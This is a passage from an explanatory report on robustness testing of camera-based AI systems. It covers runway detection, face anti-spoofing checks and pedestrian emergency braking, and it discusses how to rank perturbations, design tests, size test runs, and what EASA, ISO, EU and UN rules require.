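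At this range, mild perturbations can have a large effect. In haze with 10 kilometres of visibility, which most drivers would call clear, an object 50 metres away keeps over 98% of its contrast, while a runway 6 kilometres away keeps about 17%. Vibration that turns the camera at 10 degrees per second during a 10-millisecond exposure blurs the image by about 1.5 pixels, which is nearly a quarter of the runway's width at 6 kilometres but only 1% at 280 metres. A tester should therefore vary haze and vibration together with distance.

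Low sun is easier to plan for on a runway approach than on a road. A runway can be approached from only two directions, so a tester can calculate from the calendar when the sun will be in the camera's view.

In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (2025), Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, including Airbus researchers, measured how darkness affects runway detection in real images. They trained a detector on 1,000 real daytime photographs and tested it on 200 day and 200 night photographs from eight other airports. They also trained versions with 10,000 flight simulator images, half of them night scenes. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are higher when the detector's boxes fit the runway more closely.

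| Training images | Score by day | Score at night |
|---|---|---|
| Real, day only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Simulated, day and night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both, mixed at random | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Both, with extra training to make their features alike | 67.5 | 43.8 |

At night, the runway's lights show its outline, but most of its colour and texture disappear. The simulated images nearly tripled the night score. Chigot and colleagues don't report a night score for a model trained on simulated daytime images alone, so the improvement could come partly from the greater variety of airports. Even the best model did much worse at night than by day.

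The choice of simulator also matters. Bougacha and colleagues found that a detector trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane images but poorly on those from four other sources. Chigot and colleagues found that a detector trained on daytime X-Plane images did about as well on real daytime photographs as one trained on real images. Poor transfer between simulators therefore doesn't prove that a detector will fail with a real camera.

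The aircraft's position is also a type of perturbation. When the aircraft was slightly outside the permitted approach path, a detector trained only on permitted approaches found 57% of runways. Adding examples from just outside the path to its training raised this to about 95%. Both runway studies leave out haze, rain and low sun. Bougacha and colleagues also leave out night and require a particular set of painted markings on the runway. Testers still need to check how detectors perform when rubber, snow or wear hides those markings.

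The effect of weather on a drone can depend on how it searches for a landing site. *Visual Marker Search for Autonomous Drone Landing in Diverse Urban Environments* (2026) found that, in simulated city landings, two search methods made more errors in poor visibility. A third, which flew in a spiral, raised more false alarms in clear weather, possibly because sunlit surfaces resembled the landing marker.

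Fog also affects ground cameras that look for intruding drones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag found that detection scores fell by 96% from clear air to the thickest artificial fog. Most of the loss occurred in light to moderate fog, so testing only the two extremes would not be enough.

### What the European aviation regulator asks for

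In *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects the manufacturer to define the operational design domain with measurable parameters, including camera properties such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The manufacturer should then check that the model remains stable under small disturbances, such as sensor noise, throughout that domain.

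EASA also asks for robustness tests in adverse conditions and gives snow and fog as examples. These tests should include images unlike the training data, as well as "adversarial" cases that don't follow from the requirements but might still disrupt the model. The guidance sets no fog density or pass rate, so the manufacturer has to justify its own.

EASA includes adversarial cases, although few people would gain from misleading a landing system. It suggests finding such inputs with a worst-case search and retraining the model on them. A manufacturer that does this should repeat its fog tests afterwards, because adversarial training made image classifiers less accurate in fog when Ford and colleagues tested it.

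One of EASA's examples is a landing aid from the company Daedalean that shows the pilot guidance in daylight and good weather. The system switches off its output when the image looks unfamiliar or its uncertainty is high. Detecting those cases takes more than one kind of check. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a monitor that uses the aircraft's position and angle to decide whether the aircraft is within the operating domain. Fog changes neither, so the researchers added a second monitor that compares image properties, such as brightness and the number of edges, with those of the training images.

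EASA is still developing its rules for AI in aviation. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (*EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, 2026). In June 2026 it released a draft of its next concept paper, which covers operations where the human may be remote or absent (*EASA releases latest issue of its Concept Paper on Artificial Intelligence for comment*, 2026). Without a pilot to notice a bad result, the manufacturer would need much stronger evidence of how the system performs in haze, at night and with worn markings.

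### Masks, photographs and injected video

Someone who opens a bank account online may have to photograph their face so that software can compare it with an identity document. A fraudster who passes as someone else can gain money immediately. Tests of this software therefore routinely include physical attacks, which the industry calls presentation attacks.

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), an official evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested 82 algorithms that detect attempts to fool face recognition. The algorithms were passive, meaning they don't ask the user to blink or turn their head, and they worked from ordinary two-dimensional images. The nine types of attack included flexible silicone masks, printed photographs and photographs replayed on a screen. ID Tech Wire reported that NIST did not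 fully disclose the attack types. This makes it harder for developers to tune their software to the test than it is with Euro NCAP's test layouts, which are public.

The evaluation uses two error rates:

$$\mathrm{APCER}=\frac{\text{attacks accepted as genuine}}{\text{all attacks}},\qquad \mathrm{BPCER}=\frac{\text{genuine users rejected as attacks}}{\text{all genuine users}}$$

A supplier should quote APCER together with the rate at which its software rejects genuine users, because software that rejects everyone has a perfect APCER. For printed photographs and screen replays, the company ID R&D achieved an APCER near zero (Biometric Update, *ID R&D claims leadership among 'extremely accurate' leaders in NIST PAD test*). Realistic silicone masks were much harder to detect. Only three algorithms rejected fewer than 5% of genuine users in that test, and Biometric Update considers a higher rate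 unworkable in a real product. Combining several algorithms improved the results (Biometric Update, *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation*).

These are laboratory results from 2023, and both the attacks and the defences may have changed since. They also cover only single attempts, while a fraudster can try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is about 40%. Limiting each account to three attempts cuts this to about 3%. But a fraudster with photographs of 1,000 account holders could still expect to get into about 30 accounts, so the service also has to detect repeated attempts across accounts.

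A fraudster can print photographs of 1,000 victims cheaply, but a realistic mask of each one would be expensive. A service with many small accounts should therefore prioritize testing against photographs and replays, and one that protects a few valuable accounts should also test against masks.

In an injection attack, the fraudster bypasses the camera and feeds a stored or computer-generated video directly into the app. The fraudster owns the phone, so this is much easier than getting into a car's electronics. A presentation-attack test like NIST's cannot show whether an app would detect video that didn't come from the camera. To test that, the tester has to attack the complete app, for example by replacing the phone's camera with software that plays a video.

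### Motive, control, retries and review

The table compares these uses with a road vehicle.

| Use | Who gains from an error | Who controls the setting | Who can retry | Who reviews the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car camera | Rarely anyone, except a vandal or saboteur | Nobody | An attacker, on each passing car | The driver, if there is one |
| Tumour detection | Almost nobody | The hospital | The hospital, by rescanning | Usually a pathologist |
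| Photograph for an insurance claim | A dishonest clinic | The clinic | The clinic | An auditor, for some claims |
| Runway detection | Rarely anyone, except a saboteur | The airport for markings, nobody for weather | The pilot, by aborting the landing | The pilot, within seconds |
| Online identity check | A fraudster | The person being checked | The fraudster | Often nobody |

How much effort to spend on testing against attacks depends most on whether anyone would gain from an attack. If nobody would, most of the test budget should go to natural perturbations. If an attacker would gain and can easily retry, an average error rate is a poor guide, because the attacker will keep using whatever works.

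Retries make a system safer when an honest operator controls them. A pilot who loses sight of the runway in haze can climb away and try again, and a laboratory can rescan a blurred slide. A test for these uses should check whether the system detects a bad image early enough for someone to repeat the approach or scan.

A vision system may need less robustness if its operator can control the conditions it works in. A hospital can keep the same stain and scanner, and retest the software before changing either. An airport can repaint its markings but can't remove haze. An identity service controls neither the user's phone nor the lighting, so it has to test a wide range of both.

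Human review helps only if the reviewer sees the slides the software got wrong. Suppose software screens 10,000 slides, of which 100 show cancer, and a new scanner raises the number of missed cancers from 5 to 15. A pathologist who examines only the flagged slides will see none of the 15. Checking a random 5% of the other slides would find fewer than one of them on average. The hospital would do better to test the new scanner on 100 known cancer slides before using it on patients, because at the same miss rate the software would miss about 15 of them.

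## How should test designers choose which perturbations to test?

No manufacturer can test every combination of light, weather, clothing and speed that its cars will meet. If the test team starts with whatever software is easiest to run, it will test a lot of digital noise and probably no pedestrians in reflective strips. It is safer to start from the accident and work backwards:

1. Name the hazard, meaning what the system does wrong and who gets hurt.
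2. State the operational design domain (ODD).
3. Work out from the physics of each sensor what could disturb it within that domain.
4. Check the list against crash reports, track tests and field data.
5. Add attacks where someone has a motive and access.
6. Rank the entries, then choose the combinations, the test methods and the number of runs.
7. Revise the list after release.

Apart from the attacks and the ranking, this is broadly the process in the safety framework of the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association.

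### Physics, data or a benchmark?

Weather and traffic can combine in practically endless ways, but only a limited number of things can happen to visible light on its way to a camera's pixels. The association therefore lists perception disturbances by physical mechanism. It makes similar lists for traffic and for the car's own motion, then adds a perception disturbance to a traffic scenario, such as fog when another vehicle cuts in. ISO 34502, an international standard that Japan proposed, uses much the same three categories.

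Test designers have other places to start:

| Starting point | Strength | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor physics | Can include conditions that nobody has recorded | Can't predict which clear images a neural network will misread |
| Scenarios from traffic and crash data | Shows what happens and how often | Omits whatever the records omit |
| Very long test drives | Uses real roads and the whole car | May never meet rare conditions, and has to start again after an update |
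| Benchmark suites | Cheap and exactly repeatable | Researchers did not choose the conditions for this camera or these roads |

Germany's PEGASUS project takes the data-driven approach, sorting recorded traffic and accidents into scenarios. This appeals to regulators because they don't need a manufacturer's private data. The association objects that coverage depends on how much data exists, and that public driving data seldom show what caused a perception error. For example, a recording may show that a car braked late but not that its windscreen was smeared.

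The association is defending its own method, and its list is less complete than it suggests. Physics can identify how light fails to reach the sensor intact, but it is much less help when the light arrives intact and the network still gets the answer wrong. The camera matrix has a column for targets missing from the training data, but testers cannot derive its entries from physical laws. The reflective strips in the IIHS night tests may be an example of such a target. A physicist would list bright surfaces as a cause of saturation, but would have little reason to expect the Mazda to slow for a reflective jacket and not for reflective strips on the arms and legs.

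The association compared its traffic scenarios with accident data from Germany, the United States and Japan to look for omissions. The March 2026 version of its framework adds this check for cyclists and pedestrians. The framework has no similar check for camera disturbances, probably because accident records rarely include the camera's images.

It makes sense to draft the list of perturbations from physics, then use data to find omissions and estimate how often each one occurs. Benchmarks are most useful later, for quickly checking that a software update has not made the model worse.

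### A list for pedestrians at night

A test plan for a car with camera-based automatic emergency braking (AEB) has to cover two hazards. The main one is that the car doesn't brake in time for a pedestrian crossing after dark. The other is that it brakes hard when no one is in its path and the car behind hits it.

Suppose the ODD covers town and country roads at 20 to 70 km/h, light levels down to 0.2 lux, rain, and fog with visibility down to 50 metres. "Rain" is too vague for a test plan. The association recommends describing it by its physical effects, such as a weaker sensor signal and less grip between tyre and road. Both matter because a car that detects the pedestrian at the usual distance may still hit them on a wet road.

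Testers can draft the list of perturbations by following the light from the headlamps, which may be dirty or badly aimed, to the pedestrian and back to the sensor. The framework includes perturbations caused by the car itself, such as uneven loads that tilt a sensor and bicycle racks that block one. It also rates new tyres as medium, because they can change the camera's height.

If a car also has radar, test designers need a second list of perturbations for that sensor. Metal road joints and manhole covers get the framework's highest score for radar, though they should rarely cause problems for a camera.

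Under the framework, each entry then becomes more specific in three stages. The first is a functional scenario, such as "a pedestrian crosses in the rain at night". The second, a logical scenario, adds ranges, such as car speeds from 20 to 70 km/h. The third, a concrete scenario, fixes every value so that a driver or a simulator can run it.

The tester can check the list against known failures by looking for the entry that would have exposed each one. Based on the IIHS results, the list should cover the pattern of reflective material as well as its brightness. Based on NHTSA's investigation of Tesla, it should also include tests of how early the system detects that its view is impaired. The manufacturer's own records may contain other failures, especially cases where a driver braked hard for a pedestrian before the car reacted.

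### Attacks fall between two teams

ISO 34502 covers only limited-access highways and excludes misuse, the human-machine interface and cybersecurity (ISO, 2022). The Japanese framework has covered general roads since 2023, so it can be used for the night-time example. ISO 21448, which addresses hazards that arise without a component failure, also excludes cybersecurity threats. A team that follows only these documents will produce a test plan for natural conditions but not for attacks.

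Manufacturers have good reason to keep the two kinds of test separate, because attackers, unlike fog, adapt to their defences. But a sticker or a projected image can go untested. The safety team may regard it as an attack, while the cybersecurity team is looking for ways into the car's software and networks, and an attacker with a sticker doesn't need that access. Manufacturers should make one team responsible for physical attacks.

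For pedestrian AEB, the plan should begin with false pedestrians, because few people would gain from hiding a real one. A robber might project a human figure onto the road to stop a delivery van, and a vandal might do it for fun. ISO/SAE 21434, the main standard for vehicle cybersecurity, includes a method for rating how feasible an attack is from the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment it takes. Designers can use it to compare attacks without guessing how often they happen. A projected figure would rate as highly feasible, because it needs only a projector and a dark road.

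### Ranking the natural conditions

Claims about a detector often have no clear connection to claims about a car. One earlier safety case template included a sample limit on a vehicle's crash rate and, separately, a sample claim that a detector identifies traffic lights in 87% of images containing them. Nothing in the template showed how the second affects the first. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, supply the connection by splitting the risk into parts that engineers can measure separately. In simplified form,

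$$P(\text{crash})\approx P(s)\sum_i P(c_i)\,P(m\mid c_i)$$

where $s$ is a dangerous driving scenario, such as a pedestrian stepping out, $c_i$ is one of a set of conditions that don't overlap, such as fog, and $m$ is a pattern of errors long enough to cause a crash in that scenario. An example of such a pattern is missing an object within 20 metres in at least 30% of a drive's images. A tester can count that in stored video, but has to work out the pattern again if the planner or the brakes change.

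The simplified formula also assumes that conditions and scenarios are independent. They may not be, for example if people take more risks crossing the road in heavy rain.

For a first ranking, a simpler product is enough:

$$\text{risk}=\text{exposure}\times\text{chance of failure}\times\text{harm}$$

The numbers in the next table are invented to show the method. Exposure is how many of every 10,000 night-time encounters include the condition. Harm is the average severity of injury when the car fails, from 0 (no injury) to 10 (death).

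| Family | Exposure | Chance of failure | Harm | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlit road, dark clothing | 3,000 | 10% | 8 | 2,400 |
| Oncoming headlights | 2,000 | 8% | 6 | 960 |
| Rain | 1,000 | 15% | 6 | 900 |
| Pedestrian partly hidden | 1,500 | 10% | 4 | 600 |
| Reflective strips | 50 | 80% | 8 | 320 |
| Dense fog | 30 | 40% | 6 | 72 |

The risks can't be added up, because one encounter may involve both rain and headlights. Their order can also change easily. In a coastal town with ten times as much fog, the risk from fog would be 720, higher than the risk from partly hidden pedestrians.

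The chance of failure is hard to score before testing, because the tests are supposed to measure it. The tester has to start with a guess, run a few quick trials in every family of perturbations, and then rank the families again. A family with a very uncertain failure rate deserves early trials even if its first score is low.

The ranking can also be unfair. Reflective strips come fifth because few pedestrians wear them, but a road worker who wears them every night faces an 80% chance of failure at each encounter. The manufacturer should therefore set a maximum failure rate for every perturbation family within the ODD, even the rare ones.

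Attacks don't belong in this table, because their exposure isn't a fixed property of the road. Entering an exposure of zero would remove them from the test plan. Suppose a projected figure makes the car brake 90% of the time, with a harm score of 3. It would have to appear in about 119 of every 10,000 encounters to match the risk of reflective strips, which is hardly plausible across a whole fleet. But one person could use it on the same bend every night, and many people could copy the attack from a video within a week.

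For attacks, the tester should assume that someone will attempt one, then set limits on how often an attempt may succeed and how much harm a successful one may do. For example, if an attack could make a car detect a pedestrian who isn't there, the car might be required to brake only briefly unless a second sensor confirms the pedestrian.

### Covering every pair in 25 runs

Ranking treats conditions one at a time, but some failures need a combination. Suppose the tester chooses six factors with five levels each:

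| Factor | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light on the pedestrian | 0.2 lux | 2 lux | 5 lux | 10 lux | 20 lux |
| Clothing | Black | Grey | White | Black with reflective strips | Reflective jacket |
| Weather | Dry | Light rain | Heavy rain | Fog, 136 m visibility | Fog, 50 m visibility |
| Oncoming headlights | None | Low beams, 50 m away | Low beams, 10 m away | High beams, 50 m away | High beams, 10 m away |
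| View of the pedestrian | Clear | Bin beside the path | Legs hidden | Steps out from behind a car | Steps out from behind a van |
| Car's speed | 20 km/h | 30 km/h | 40 km/h | 55 km/h | 70 km/h |

There are $5^6=15{,}625$ combinations. At six minutes per run, testing each of them once would take about 1,560 hours. Pairwise testing instead makes sure that every level of each factor meets every level of each other factor at least once. This takes only 25 runs. Let $a$ and $b$ each take the values 0 to 4, which gives 25 pairs of values, and set the levels of the six factors in each run to

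$$a,\quad b,\quad a+b,\quad a+2b,\quad a+3b,\quad a+4b$$

keeping only the remainder after dividing by 5. With $a=2$ and $b=3$, the levels are 2, 3, 0, 3, 1 and 4. In that run, a pedestrian in reflective strips crosses under 5 lux on a dry night, beside a bin, with high beams 50 metres away, in front of a car doing 70 km/h.

The method works because the levels of any two factors determine $a$ and $b$, so no combination of their levels can occur in two runs. Six factors form 15 pairs, each with 25 combinations of levels, which makes 375 combinations in all. Each run covers 15 of them, so covering all 375 takes at least 25 runs, and these 25 runs cover each combination exactly once.

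The 25 runs cover only a fifth of all combinations of three levels, so they would probably miss a failure that occurs only when reflective strips, heavy rain and nearby high beams combine. A similar construction covers every combination of three levels in 125 runs, which is practical in a simulator and possible on a track.

Some combinations may be physically impossible or outside the ODD. Deleting the runs that contain them would also remove other pairs that no other run covers. Pairwise test software can rearrange the plan to avoid the forbidden combinations, perhaps with a few extra runs. Testing fog and heavy rain may require a special chamber or a simulator, and any simulator needs checking against real images first.

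Passing all 25 runs is weak evidence of safety because each combination has been tried only once. The aim is to find weak spots, which the tester can then examine with repeated runs.

### How many runs are enough?

If a system's true failure rate is $p$, the chance that it gets through $n$ independent runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below $p$, the tester needs enough runs to bring that chance down to 5%:

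$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

This gives 299 runs for a failure rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Supporting the 1% claim takes 473 runs in total if one failure occurs and 628 if two occur. The tester has to decide in advance how many failures to allow.

A team that keeps restarting a failed test without changing the software will eventually pass a bad system. A car that fails on exactly 1% of runs has a 5% chance of passing one 299-run test, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten such tests. Restarting is right when engineers have fixed the fault.

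The runs also have to be independent, and 300 video frames from one drive are not 300 trials. Even separate runs on the same night share the same moisture, camera temperature and dummy. Suppose a team does ten runs on each of 30 nights, and results from the same night have a correlation of 0.2. The 300 runs then carry about as much information as

$$\frac{300}{1+9\times0.2}\approx107$$

independent ones. If none fails, the team has shown only that the failure rate is below about 2.8%.

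Spreading 300 runs across the ODD in proportion to exposure would test the overall failure rate but could miss a rare condition entirely. A condition present in 0.5% of encounters has a 22% chance of not appearing in any of the 300 runs. The tester should therefore set a number for each family. If the manufacturer wants no family's risk to exceed 300 in the invented ranking, the limits are as follows:

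| Family | Highest failure rate allowed | Runs without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Unlit road, dark clothing | 1.25% | 239 |
| Oncoming headlights | 2.5% | 119 |
| Rain | 5% | 59 |
| Pedestrian partly hidden | 5% | 59 |
| Reflective strips | 75% | 3 |
| Dense fog | No limit | 0 |

The absurd results in the last two rows show why every family needs a maximum failure rate. With a maximum of 10%, reflective strips and dense fog each need 29 runs, which brings the total to 534 runs. At six minutes per run, that is about 53 hours on the track. These runs test only for missed pedestrians, so the team also needs long drives with nobody in the road to count false braking.

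### Revising the list after release

Under the Japanese framework, manufacturers should find the root cause of each incident after release, so that the next version can handle conditions nobody foresaw at launch.

Field data can also replace guesses in the ranking. If a fleet records light level, wiper speed and estimated visibility, the tester can soon tell how often its cars drive in rain or fog at night. The tester should repeat the ranking when the manufacturer changes the vision model or the camera, enters a country with a different climate, or learns of a new attack. The tester should also keep old tests in the plan, since a new model may reintroduce a failure that had been fixed in the previous one.

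### What the standards leave open

None of the main standards contains a finished list of perturbations with severities and pass rates.

| Standard | What it asks for | What the designer has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Find the triggering conditions and show that the remaining risk is acceptable | Which conditions to test and what risk is acceptable |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Set safety requirements for AI components and their data, and support them with evidence | The measures and thresholds for each component |
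| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Assess the robustness of neural networks by statistical, formal or empirical methods | Which image changes matter for the product |
| ISO 34502 | Build tests from scenarios that are foreseeable and preventable | The parameter ranges for the ODD |

ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers formal methods, which can prove that a network's output stays within set limits for every input in a defined range. Such a proof is stronger than any number of test runs, but only within that range. The range is easy to define for a small change in brightness but hard for a wet windscreen.

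*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes how ISO 21448 handles the remaining risk. A hazard needs further assessment if it could injure someone and people can't generally control it. The manufacturer then chooses a principle for acceptable risk, such as that the system must be at least as safe as the one it replaces, or that its benefits must outweigh any new risks. It uses that principle to derive a measurable target for each class of scenario. These two principles can lead to different targets, so the test report should name the principle the manufacturer used.

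Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm also warn against assuming, as some engineers do, that a component rated "quality management" needs no further safety analysis. This is the lowest hazard rating in ISO 26262, the standard for faults in a car's electronics, and it requires no special safety measures. The standard rates hazards by severity, exposure and controllability.

In the researchers' example, software that decides whether a car is within the operational design domain (ODD) for hands-off driving gets the lowest rating because the driver remains responsible. But if the software wrongly decides that conditions are suitable, drivers may take their hands off the wheel when they need to steer, and the researchers' second analysis found that this could cause severe injuries. Degradation detection does a similar job, so it needs its own tests in fog, glare and dirt whatever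 its rating.

### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Where appropriate, they must also have measures against attacks, including adversarial examples and tampering with the training data. Unlike ISO 34502, the article covers both natural and malicious causes, but it sets no fog density, pixel limit or pass rate.

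Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply directly to cars. The Act divides product laws into two lists, and vehicle approval is in the second, Section B of Annex I, along with aviation. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, only a few articles apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, and Article 15 is not among them. Some of those articles require the European Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules, so Article 15 could reach cars later through vehicle law.

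The amendment also delayed the rules for high-risk systems, because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready:

| Use | When Article 15 applies |
|---|---|
| High-risk stand-alone systems, such as some biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products on the first list, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Cars and aircraft | Not directly |

The Commission may limit some requirements, including Article 15, for products on the first list where product law already gives equal protection. A system on sale before the obligations start for it can stay on sale unchanged, but the full obligations apply if its design changes significantly. A supplier that replaces the vision model in its tumour detector after August 2028 may therefore have to produce evidence of robustness that was not required for the old model.

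### The 2026 United Nations rules

In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a model that countries can write into their own law. A parallel text, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals.

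Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. A UN official expects it to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. In January, NHTSA invited comments in the United States on the draft model text (*Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). The law firm Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

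The draft that Sidley reviewed requires manufacturers to describe the ODD, including weather and lighting, and to monitor their vehicles after release. They must also present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The system has to detect and respond to objects that affect its driving, but the draft sets no numerical performance limits. Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. The guidance document should help authorities judge, for example, whether a simulation is credible.

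These rules apply to systems that do all the driving, such as robotaxis, but not to ordinary AEB. Unlike the US braking rule for AEB, they cover whatever weather the manufacturer includes in the ODD, but they don't specify how severe the tests must be. A robotaxi company that includes fog in its ODD must choose the visibilities, the number of runs and the permitted failure rate itself, and defend those choices to the approval authority.
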